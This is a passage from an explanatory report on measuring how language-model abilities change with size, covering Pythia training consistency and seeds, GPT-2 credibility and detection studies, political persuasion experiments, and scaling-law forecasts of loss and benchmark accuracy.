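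They link the fall to an effect that other researchers call saturation. A narrow model has to produce scores for tens of thousands of possible tokens from a few hundred numbers, and this constraint can degrade its internal representations late in training. Part of the gap between small and large models at the end of a fixed-token ladder may therefore come from this late decline, which researchers can test for by checking an earlier checkpoint.

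A fixed-ratio ladder built from Pythia's checkpoints would compare models at very different stages of their training schedules. If each model were taken at the point where it had processed 20 tokens per parameter, the 70M model would come from around step 670 of 143,000, when its learning rate was still rising towards its peak. The 12B model would be near the end of its schedule.

### Learning rate and batch size

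The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. In Pythia it rises during a short warm-up and then declines smoothly to a tenth of its peak. The peak is about eight times lower for the largest model than for the smallest, because large models tend to become unstable at rates that suit small ones. Giving every model the same learning rate would put some at a disadvantage, so a developer has to choose every model's rate by the same rule, even though the rates differ.

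EleutherAI did not keep training quite consistent across sizes in the preliminary version of Pythia. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak for models up to 2.8 billion parameters but to zero for the two largest. A sudden improvement between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters could therefore have come from the different final learning rates rather than the increase in size. Batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment, also differed: three models used 4 million tokens per step and the others used 2 million.

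EleutherAI retrained every model with about 2.1 million tokens per step and the same rule for the learning rate, and replaced the public versions in March 2023. Biderman and colleagues repeated their analyses and found that the corrections did not significantly change the results. Training both sets of models twice took about 544,000 processor hours, half of them for the second attempt. Most developers would not repeat their training to remove such a doubt, so other ladders may have similar mismatches, and their training settings are worth checking.

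### Random seeds

Two models of the same size can turn out differently even with the same data and settings. Training starts from random parameters and usually shuffles the text, and a number called the seed determines both. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine runs with different seeds to the existing one at each of five sizes, for fifty in total.

Larger models consistently scored higher on tasks where the models did better than guessing, and runs of the same size had similar accuracy. But two of the ten 410M runs had sudden jumps in loss and ended up scoring well below the rest. Anyone whose only 410M run was one of those two would have underestimated the benefit of moving from 160 million to 410 million parameters. Ten runs are too few to tell how common such failures are, since two in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%.

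Runs with similar scores also differed on individual questions. Their agreement at the end of training was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A list of questions that a larger model answers correctly and a smaller one gets wrong will therefore include some whose results would change with another seed.

Fixing the order of the data, as Pythia does, removes little of this variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares sets of five 300-million-parameter models. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting parameters and the data order varied, and 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with the same data order, though accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing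 sensible endings, was fairly stable.

Variation between runs matters more when the gap between two neighbouring rungs is small. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. If a neighbouring size varied by the same amount, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.25, or 0.35 points. A gap of less than about 0.7 points could then easily be due to chance. This is only a rough guide, because it is based on three runs. The same runs spread over 1.6 points on BLiMP, a grammar test, so a gap that would be convincing on the average score could be due to chance on BLiMP.

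Averages over many tasks usually vary less than scores on single tasks. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of training for a 1.6-billion-parameter model on three separate sets of data. The average over ten tasks stayed between 55.5 and 55.7, while scores on one test of common sense ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. Because the three runs shared the first nine tenths of their training, these figures probably understate the variation between complete runs.

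A developer who can train only one model per size can still learn which tests are noisy by comparing scores across the last few checkpoints of the run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) used ten 1-billion-parameter models to show that tests whose scores vary between seeds also tend to vary between these checkpoints. The comparison takes very little compute, but it cannot show that a whole run has gone badly.

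Fine-tuning adds variation of its own. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs was about twice the ±3.4 points of uncertainty from having only 1,000 test questions. The error bars that developers publish with benchmark scores usually cover only the uncertainty from the limited number of questions.

The PolyPythias runs stop at 410 million parameters, so the larger Pythia models have no comparable set of repeat runs. On Rivière and Trott's test, the 6.9B model scored 0.60, slightly above the 12B model's 0.57. With only one run of each, it is unclear whether the larger size lowered the score or the difference came from variation between runs.

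### Saved checkpoints

EleutherAI saved each Pythia model 154 times: before training, after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 steps, and then every 1,000 steps. If a developer saves models of different sizes at different points, researchers cannot compare them at the same stage of training. Biderman and colleagues found that developers of other suites often published more checkpoints for the smaller models than for the larger ones.

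Checkpoints show whether a difference between two sizes is lasting or only one of timing. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared the probability each model assigned to a word with three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words in a large body of text, and how similar its meaning is to the words around it.

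All the models went through the same phases. At first their predictions mainly tracked how common each word was. They then shifted towards the statistics of five-word sequences, and then the pattern stabilized. At the peak of the first phase, the three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. The small models shifted less, and their predictions continued to depend more heavily on word frequency.

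The timing of the phases was less consistent. They generally came earlier in larger Pythia models, but in Open-GPT2, a separate set of models based on two GPT-2 sizes, they came later in the larger one. Two sizes are weak evidence that the trend reverses, but they are enough to cast doubt on a general rule about size and timing drawn from Pythia alone.

Results can also depend on how researchers define when a model has acquired a skill. Liu and colleagues found a stable order of skills only when they used a fixed accuracy, such as 80%, as the threshold, and the order disappeared when they used a fraction of each model's own best score. They also left out the Pythia models below 410 million parameters because these performed too poorly, so even carefully trained models in a ladder can be useless for a particular question.

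### The same design in Chinese

Few languages other than English have a ladder like Pythia, so researchers have often had to compare models with different designs, tokenizers and training data, and could not isolate the effect of size. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Chinese suite built on Pythia's plan. It has five sizes from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on the same 30 billion tokens, with 40 checkpoints per size. The ratio of tokens to parameters falls from about 2,100 for the smallest model to about 21 for the largest. At each size the two suites share, this is a tenth of Pythia's ratio, because Pythia was trained on ten times as many tokens.

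The team used surprisal, the −ln p that loss averages over a text, to predict how long people look at each word when they read. The predictions of total reading time already took account of word length and frequency, and the table shows how much adding surprisal improved them. Higher is better, but only figures in the same row are comparable, because the collections differ in size.

| Reading material | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
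|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models did better on the novel, a mid-sized model did best on the news reports, and the largest model did clearly worst on the encyclopedia-style passages. A researcher who used only one of these collections could have confidently reported a trend in either direction, depending on the collection. A well-built ladder rules out many other explanations for a difference between models, but a result on one test still may not hold on others.

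### Families built as products

Most model families that people download come from companies that designed them for use, not for comparing sizes. Besides size, the models in a family may differ in training data, distillation from larger models, and post-training, which is all the training after the first round, including instruction tuning.

Suppose a developer distils its 4-billion-parameter model from its 30-billion one and trains the sizes in between without distillation. The smallest model will probably score higher than it would have without distillation, which makes the benefit of size look smaller. If the developer instead gives only the largest model extra post-training, the benefit will look larger. Readers could not detect either choice from the benchmark scores alone.

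Comparing sizes across generations can be misleading, as Google DeepMind's Gemma family shows. The smallest Gemma 4 model beats the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model at competition mathematics, probably because only the new one reasons at length before answering. Comparing the two by size alone would suggest that models get worse at mathematics as they grow. On MMLU-Pro, the older model leads by only 7.6 points despite being nearly twelve times as large, so here the change of generation hides much of the effect of size.

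Comparisons within Gemma 4 are safer, but the models may still differ in more than size. The score for tool use rises by 27 points from E4B to the 12B model but by only 8 from the 12B to the 31B model. This could reflect a threshold between 4.5 and 12 billion parameters, or differences in design or instruction tuning. Testing the base versions would remove the differences in instruction tuning, but not those in design or pretraining.

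For decisions about release, however, product families are better evidence than controlled ladders of what a particular model can do. People download the finished model, with whatever abilities distillation and post-training have given it, so its developer has to test that model. Research suites are also small and dated by comparison. Inkling, for example, was trained on 150 times as many tokens as Pythia. Controlled ladders are still the better evidence about the effect of size.

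### A checklist for claims about size

Before accepting that a published ladder supports a claim about size, a reader can ask:

- Are there at least three sizes over a wide range, with parameters counted the same way for each?
- Did every size use the same tokenizer and the same training text, preferably in the same order?
- Does the claim concern larger models trained on the same text, or larger models trained on more text, and does the ladder match it?
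- Did the developer use one consistent rule for learning rates and batch sizes, and did every run finish its schedule?
- Is the gap between neighbouring sizes larger than the variation between repeated runs?
- Did all the models have the same post-training, and did any of them learn from a larger one?
- Does the trend appear on more than one test and in more than one family?

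## Measuring how text quality changes with size

A well-built ladder limits how its models differ, but a developer still has to choose what to measure. The three usual measures of text quality are loss on text kept out of training, the judgement of human readers, and how well a program can tell the model's text from human writing. A comparison of the same two models can give different results depending on the measure.

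### Loss, human judgement and detection

Loss is the easiest of these measures to collect, because a program can compute it for every checkpoint without human readers. It is precise when measured over millions of tokens. Loss usually falls as models grow, along a curve smooth enough that developers can extrapolate it to larger models.

Loss measures how well a model predicts each next token of text that a person wrote, so it doesn't test the model's own writing. When a model generates text, it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. Loss also gives every token the same weight. One reader of a GPT-2 news story complained that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Learning to avoid such a blunder would make a model much more credible but would barely lower its average loss.

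Loss also doesn't depend on how a developer picks words from the model's probabilities. Limiting GPT-2 to the 40 most likely tokens, as OpenAI did for half of its published samples, leaves the loss unchanged, but it raised a simple detector's accuracy on the largest model's text from 74% to 93%.

Human readers judge the finished text, which is what matters if the worry is that people will be deceived. Researchers have asked them whether a text is credible, whether a machine wrote it, and what they think of a political issue after reading it. These questions are separate, since a reader may suspect that a machine wrote an article and still believe it. Human tests are slow and noisy, and their results depend on the topic and the participants.

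Researchers measure how detectable machine text is by training a program called a classifier on examples of human and machine text, then counting how often it labels new examples correctly. If its accuracy falls as models grow, the larger models' text is harder for that classifier to tell from human writing. A classifier can rely on patterns that no reader would notice, so its results may not match human judgement. In *Show, Write, and Retrieve* (2021), paid annotators had the most trouble recognising articles from the generator ENGINE-XL as machine-written, but OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 still detected them reliably.

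### The Cornell study of GPT-2

The best evidence from human readers on GPT-2's sizes comes from a study by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch, which Solaiman and colleagues included as an appendix to OpenAI's report. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the 355M, 774M and 1.5B models. Every story started from the same prompt, the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other stray text, but nobody picked out the better stories.

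Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10. The mean score was 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the 1.5B model. They did not test the 124M model.

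Many respondents wrote that they could not follow the story's logic, and some suspected it was fake news. None indicated that they thought a machine had written it.

The study used stories about only one event, so its scores may not apply to other subjects. The researchers also tested the sizes one after another, beginning with the 355M model, instead of assigning each new respondent to a size at random. Changes in who signed up or in the news about North Korea could therefore be mistaken for effects of model size. The respondents were more female, more Democratic and better educated than the American population. Kreps and McCain thought that better-educated readers might notice more errors, in which case the general public would give higher scores.

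In earlier tests, a person selected the samples to imitate a disinformation operation, in which someone would generate many articles and publish only the best. Solaiman and colleagues report that readers judged the samples from the 355M model credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger models about 75%. In August 2019, OpenAI reported that in one group of readers, 72% found the GPT-2 samples credible and 83% found real *New York Times* articles credible.

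Percentages judged credible can't be converted into mean scores on a ten-point scale, but both tests suggest an improvement between 355M and 774M and little or none afterwards. The hand-picked samples also show that human effort can partly make up for a smaller model. Someone with the 774M model can generate twenty stories and keep the best one. A larger model may be useful mainly because fewer of its stories have to be thrown away, which a survey of hand-picked samples would not measure.

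For someone who selects stories, the number of very good ones matters more than the average. Nineteen of the 200 readers gave the 1.5B model's story a 10 and another 19 gave it a 9. For the 774M model's story, 14 readers gave each score. Kreps and McCain concluded that the largest model's best stories were more credible than those of the next size down. They may be right, but with groups this small, the difference between 19% and 14% of readers could easily be due to chance.

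### Was the last gain small?

OpenAI wrote that the increase in credibility from the 774M model to the 1.5B model "seems low". The measured increase was 0.19 points. The text of the study does not give the variation in individual scores, so estimating how far the true increase might be from 0.19 requires an assumption about that variation.

Suppose the standard deviation was 2 points, a plausible figure for a ten-point scale. The standard error of a difference between two groups of 200 is then:

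2 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.2

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured difference.

| Comparison | Measured difference | 95% interval, assuming a standard deviation of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 355M to 774M | 0.65 | 0.26 to 1.04 |
| 774M to 1.5B | 0.19 | −0.20 to 0.58 |
| 355M to 1.5B | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.23 |

The results are therefore compatible with no improvement from the last step, and also with one nearly as large as the gain measured from the step before. Kreps and McCain correctly reported that the difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the models were equally credible. The researchers expected the difference to become significant with more respondents.

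How many more? For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.19, each group would need:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 0.19² ≈ 1,700 people

That is more than eight times the number they had. This figure depends a good deal on the assumed standard deviation, but the basic conclusion depends on it less. With 200 people per group, a difference of 0.19 would be significant only if the standard deviation of individual scores were less than about 1 point.

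It is also unclear whether the gains were slowing down. The two steps were proportionally similar, with size increasing 2.2 times from 355M to 774M and doubling from 774M to 1.5B. The second gain was 0.46 points smaller than the first, but under the same assumption the interval for that change runs from −1.14 to 0.22, so a steady gain at each doubling would also fit the data.

OpenAI's reading thus fairly described the best estimate, but the study was too small to support much confidence in that estimate. An increase of 0.19 would result if about one reader in five raised one of the three ratings by one step. Kreps and McCain inferred from the scores that the 1.5B model did not have a significantly higher capability for misuse, but a survey of credibility cannot establish that. Even a well-established finding that the increase was small would not settle whether a release was justified.

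### Detection by size

When OpenAI published its dataset of GPT-2 outputs in May 2019, it included a simple detector for others to improve on. The detector counts the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a document, gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection as a whole, and combines the counts into a probability that a machine wrote the document. Clark, Radford and Wu reported its accuracy for all four sizes, under the original parameter counts:

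| Model | Choosing among all tokens | Choosing among the 40 likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| 124M | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 355M | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774M | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5B | 74.3% | 92.7% |

With all tokens allowed, accuracy fell by 14 points from the smallest model to the largest, and almost all of the fall came between 355M and 774M. The Cornell scores, a very different measure, also rose most at that step. However, OpenAI trained only one model of each size, so the 774M run may simply have turned out well.

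Limiting the choice to the 40 likeliest tokens makes detection much easier, because the model then hardly ever uses an unusual word, and a program that counts words can pick up on the shortage. The detector's error rate a little more than doubled with model size in both cases, rising from 11.7% to 25.7% without the limit and from 3.2% to 7.3% with it. Someone looking only at accuracy could easily conclude that size hardly matters with the limit, because accuracy fell by only 4 points, compared with 14 without it.

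Longer documents were easier to classify. Clark and colleagues put accuracy about 15% lower for passages of 500 characters. Many social media posts are even shorter, and OpenAI was worried that people would misuse its models to write them.

In November, OpenAI published a much better detector, with a detection rate of about 95%. OpenAI built it by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model designed for analysing text, to distinguish the 1.5B model's output from web pages written by people. The score of 74% in May was therefore low partly because the detector was weak and partly because the text was good. OpenAI still found that larger models' text was harder to classify, and it expected the trend to continue.

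When few posts are machine-written, a detector with 95% accuracy flags more human posts than machine-written ones. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 posts on a website are machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It flags 950 machine-written posts and 4,950 human ones, so only 16% of its flags are correct. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 999 machine-written posts and 99 human ones, and 91% of its flags would be correct. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a system in real use would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

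A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of mistake a detector makes. When the Middlebury researchers used Grover to detect their GPT-2 propaganda, it missed most of the machine text in a small sample but labelled nearly all the human text correctly, so they still saw a use for it in examining a suspicious account or network. There, even one or two per cent of posts flagged as machine-written would be informative. It would be of little use for judging single posts.

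### Whether publishing a generator helps detection

Zellers argued for releasing Grover on the grounds that the best generator makes the best starting point for a detector. A generator's probabilities contain detailed information about which words it tends to choose, and the Grover team had built its detector on that basis. If they were right, withholding a large model leaves defenders less able to detect text from a similar model that someone else has trained.

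OpenAI's results partly contradicted this. Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa made a more accurate detector than a GPT-2 model of the same capacity. RoBERTa uses the words on both sides of each position, which helps it classify finished text but makes it poorly suited to writing. The two versions that OpenAI used had 125 million and 355 million parameters, far fewer than the model whose text they detected. A developer could therefore release a good detector without also releasing a good text generator.

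OpenAI needed text from the generator to train the detector. Detection became more accurate and robust when the training examples came from larger models. But a developer can publish samples without the weights, as OpenAI did in May. The Middlebury researchers also noted that Grover's detector improved quickly after training on even small amounts of a new model's output.

The Grover team's argument for publishing the generator is stronger when the adversary modifies the model. Fine-tuning a generator or changing how it picks words reduces a detector's accuracy, and published samples cover only the settings that the developer chose. With the weights, a researcher can imitate the adversary's changes and train a detector on the results. So publishing the weights probably does help defenders, but mostly against people who could modify the model only because the weights were published. A developer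 that shares the weights only with selected researchers can get much of the benefit without giving them to adversaries, though fewer people will then work on the defence.

### GPT-3 and the limits of human detection

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), extended the human test to eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The team gave the models three earlier news articles as examples and had them write new ones of about 200 words, then asked people whether a human or a machine had written each article. Accuracy tended to fall towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing, as the models grew, and was about 52% for the largest model.

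People judged articles from the team's control model correctly about 86% of the time. The difference between 86% and 52% overstates the effect of size, because the control was deliberately bad and does not belong on the ladder.

How well people recognise machine text also depends on the task. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier research, reports that machine text is easier to recognise in longer passages. It also describes a test in which passages switched partway from human text to text from a model with around 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2. Graduate students in AI found the switch point 23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

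Human detection can no longer be used to compare larger models once accuracy is close to 50%, because a better model has almost no room to score differently. By 2026 small models had reached this point too. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people. The participants could not reliably separate human articles from those of six language models, including open-weight models with as few as 7 billion parameters. In 2020 this result was remarkable for a model with 175 billion parameters, 25 times as many. As with the Cornell scores, failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, and roughly two judgements per person, spread over six models, would not reveal a small one.

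### Persuasion by a single message

Researchers can avoid the limit at 50% by measuring how a text changes its readers' opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. Twenty-two were open-weight models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were among the strongest commercial models when the experiment took place in spring 2024.

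Each model wrote three messages of around 200 words on each of ten political positions, such as abolishing the electoral college. Participants read either one message, written by a model or a human, or no message, and rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between those who read a message and those who read none.

The team fine-tuned all 22 open models on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, so differences in tuning could not explain differences between the models. The models came from five families with different training data, but the result held when the team accounted for differences between families.

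A model of average size in the sample, 37.9 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.77 points. The effect grew by about 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameter count (1.26 points per unit of its natural logarithm). The commercial models were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages.

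*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, the 2024 preprint, described this pattern as logarithmic. The published version compared other curves and found that one that levels off fitted somewhat better. The logarithmic curve predicts a gain of 2.9 points from going from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters, while the curve that levels off predicts less than 1 point. The data are of limited help in choosing between them, because only the two commercial models are near the top of the size range and their developers have not disclosed the models' sizes.

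To find out why larger models were more persuasive, the team scored each message for whether it was legible, on topic and on the right side of the argument. Models that often failed at these basics persuaded nobody. After the team controlled for this score, parameter count was no longer significantly associated with persuasion. Length, emotional language and moral language did not predict persuasion either.

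This suggests that size helped mainly by making models competent enough to write a proper argument, and both commercial models already had perfect scores. The explanation is plausible but unproven. Models were not assigned their scores at random, so something else that improves with size could be responsible, and the team did not plan this part of the analysis in advance. If the explanation is right, the GPT-2 ladder was unusual because all its sizes fell in a range where basic coherence was still improving, so the rise in credibility that Kreps and McCain measured is a poor guide to larger models.

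### Size compared with post-training and prompting

Unlike a fixed message, a chatbot can answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 models that tried to change their minds. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. However, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

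*Levers* measured size by training compute. It gave a set of open models identical post-training to isolate the effect of size. Ten times the compute added 1.83 points among these models. For models with their developers' own post-training, the estimate was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85.

Someone who compared only the commercial models could even have concluded that larger ones were less persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.76 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.51 and Grok-3 by 9.05, although GPT-4o is thought to be the smallest of the three. These models differ in post-training as well as size, and the experiment offers a way to compare the two:

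| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, across all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the training compute, with identical post-training | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| A second model to choose the most persuasive reply, for two Llama models | 2.32 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
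| Information about the person | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the 3.50-point difference between them probably comes from post-training. The overall trend predicts a smaller gain, 3.19 points, from a hundredfold increase in compute, and only about half a point from a doubling. A developer comparing neighbouring sizes would therefore need to use the same prompt and post-training for both, because an accidental difference in either could easily exceed the effect of size.

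The result for the second model, Llama 3.1 8B, depended on a separate reward model, which the researchers trained to score possible replies by how much each would change a person's opinion. At every turn, Llama wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model chose one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said the finding showed that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive" as massive commercial ones.

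But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations, so the complete system was large. Fine-tuning the Llama models on examples of successful conversations, the method closest to Hackenburg's description, did not make them significantly more persuasive. The experiment shows that someone can make a small open model much more persuasive without changing its parameters, but not that they could do so with only the computing power needed to run the small model.

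Measures of persuasion also don't show whether the text is true. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the changes that increased persuasion often reduced accuracy. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one. When the newer version was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under another prompt. Among models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Larger size and newer post-training therefore both increased persuasion but had opposite effects on accuracy, which a developer who measured only persuasion would miss.

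In the newest experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against people ranging from ordinary members of the public to champion debaters. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, and by 4.1 in a rematch after the debaters had practised against the AI.

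The gap closed when the researchers made the models write at human length and speed. Without these limits, the models averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second. When they were limited to about 55 words and a delay of around 90 seconds, their persuasiveness fell by 4.2 points, to the level of the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. The 4.2-point drop is larger than the effect of a hundredfold difference in compute, as estimated from the trend in *Levers*, though the two figures come from separate experiments.

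Most of the effect also faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The studies of model size rely mainly on opinions recorded straight after a message or conversation, so they are better evidence of the relative persuasiveness of different sizes than of how much any model would change people's beliefs months later.

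## Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

A prediction ladder lets a developer estimate what a larger model can do from the results of smaller ones, whereas reader surveys, detectors and persuasion experiments all need a finished model. Such estimates work well for loss and less well for accuracy on a particular test, and they can fail completely for abilities that the small models lack.

### The loss formula

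The usual formula gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. It is above zero because even a perfect model cannot always predict which of several reasonable words a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to finished training runs.

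Hoffmann and colleagues popularised this form in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They estimated A at 406.4 and α at 0.34, which gives these values for the size term, A/N^α, at the four GPT-2 sizes:

| Parameters | Size term |
|---|---|
| 124M | 0.72 |
| 355M | 0.50 |
| 774M | 0.39 |
| 1.5B | 0.30 |

The figures only illustrate the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to their own models, not to GPT-2, and other researchers later disputed those constants.

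With α at 0.34, each doubling of the number of parameters multiplies the size term by 2^−0.34, or about 0.79, which cuts it by roughly a fifth. Under this rule, the first step up the GPT-2 ladder lowers the loss by about 0.22 and the last by less than 0.1. A small gain between the two largest models, like the one in the Cornell survey, is therefore not evidence that increasing size has stopped helping.

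Estimating the constants is difficult. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the two most influential studies contradicted each other. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) concluded that, as compute grows, parameters should increase much faster than training text. This led developers to train early models such as GPT-3 on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices that mostly affect small models, such as whether to count the token tables as parameters.

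Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. The results depended most on how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. When they kept the best of 4 combinations, the results followed no visible curve. With 64, the curve was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

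Small models need careful tuning because fewer settings work well for them. Only 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer puts the same modest effort into tuning every size, the small models will probably look worse than they should, which makes the scaling curve too steep and exaggerates the benefit of size.

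Long extrapolations are risky even with careful tuning. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out because the estimates of E varied widely. In a very large model, the other two terms are small and most of the loss is E, but small models provide little information about E. The team also compared two ways of arranging a model's layers. The same runs implied that the second would eventually overtake the first if each had its own E, but would stay behind if they shared one.

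### Forecasting accuracy in two steps

A developer cannot tell from a forecast of loss on ordinary text how many exam questions a model will answer correctly. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) forecast the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models on eight multiple-choice tests. One model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion.

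The ladder had four sizes: 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, not counting token embeddings. The team trained four models of each size, on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, for a total of sixteen. All had the same basic design and mix of training text as the targets. Training them took 5.2 × 10²¹ operations, or 3.2% of the compute for the 7B target and 1.3% of that for the 13B target.

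The first step is to forecast what the team calls task loss, which is the model's total loss on the text of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. Dividing by bytes makes the choice of tokenizer matter less. For each test, the team fitted the loss formula to the sixteen task losses. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, the fit implies that the 7B model's loss consists of 0.45 that no increase in model size or training text would remove, about 0.2 from limited size and about 0.1 from limited text.

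The second step converts task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The constant a is negative here, so accuracy rises as loss falls. Accuracy is near chance when loss is high, rises fastest around the loss L₀, and levels off near 100%. The constant k sets how steep the rise is. The team had about 1,400 data points for this step, because every saved checkpoint of every ladder model gives a loss and an accuracy. A model's answer to a question is the option with the lowest loss.

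To make a forecast, the team put the target's N and D into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second. The errors below are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Test | Subject | Questions | Error for 7B | Error for 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | Everyday physics | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | Sensible endings | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
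| Social IQa | Social situations | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was about 4 points for both targets, but the size and source of the error varied by test. On ARC-Easy, the first step overestimated the loss by 13% for the 7B model and 16% for the 13B model, so both did much better than forecast. On OpenBookQA, the forecast loss was within about 1%, and most of the error came from the second step. On CommonsenseQA, the forecast loss was 12% to 19% too low, but the accuracy forecast was only 3 or 4 points off because accuracy on that test changes little with loss.

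The fitted constants may explain the failure on ARC-Challenge. The exponent on size is 0.79, compared with 0.23 for MMLU, so the size term falls from about 0.20 at 190 million parameters to 0.01 at 7 billion. The fit therefore predicted almost no further gain from size, but the real models did better than forecast. With only four sizes, a few noisy results can easily produce such a high exponent.

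Predictions are less accurate when the ladder uses less compute. With 0.1% of the 7B target's compute, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. The team found that limited compute is better used for larger ladder models than for longer training. The team also used the same ladder to forecast the performance of OLMo 2 32B, and the errors were larger.

The target OLMo 2 models had not gone through the final stage of pretraining or any instruction tuning, so the forecasts do not cover the finished models considered for release.

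### Which tests give reliable forecasts

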